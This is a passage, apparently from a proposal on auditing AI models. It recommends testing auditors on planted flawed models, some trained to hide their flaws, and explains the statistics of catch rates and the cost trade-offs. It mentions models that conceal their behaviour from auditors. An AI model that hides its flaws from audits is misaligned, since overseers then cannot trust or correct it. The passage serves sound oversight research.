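A separate group should first prepare a mix of harmless and flawed models for the auditors to test, with some of the flawed ones trained to hide what they do. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because auditors who miss 10% of such flaws on average would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Ruling out a 1% miss rate with similar confidence would take about 300 flawed models. The company should therefore publish the number of flaws as well as the percentage caught, and keep limits on what the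 new model can do unsupervised even after a clean audit.

This would probably cost more than $1 million and delay the project by months. If the company can't afford all of it, it should drop the second judge before it drops the outside choice of hazards. People can rescore saved transcripts later, but there will be no transcripts for hazards that nobody tested.
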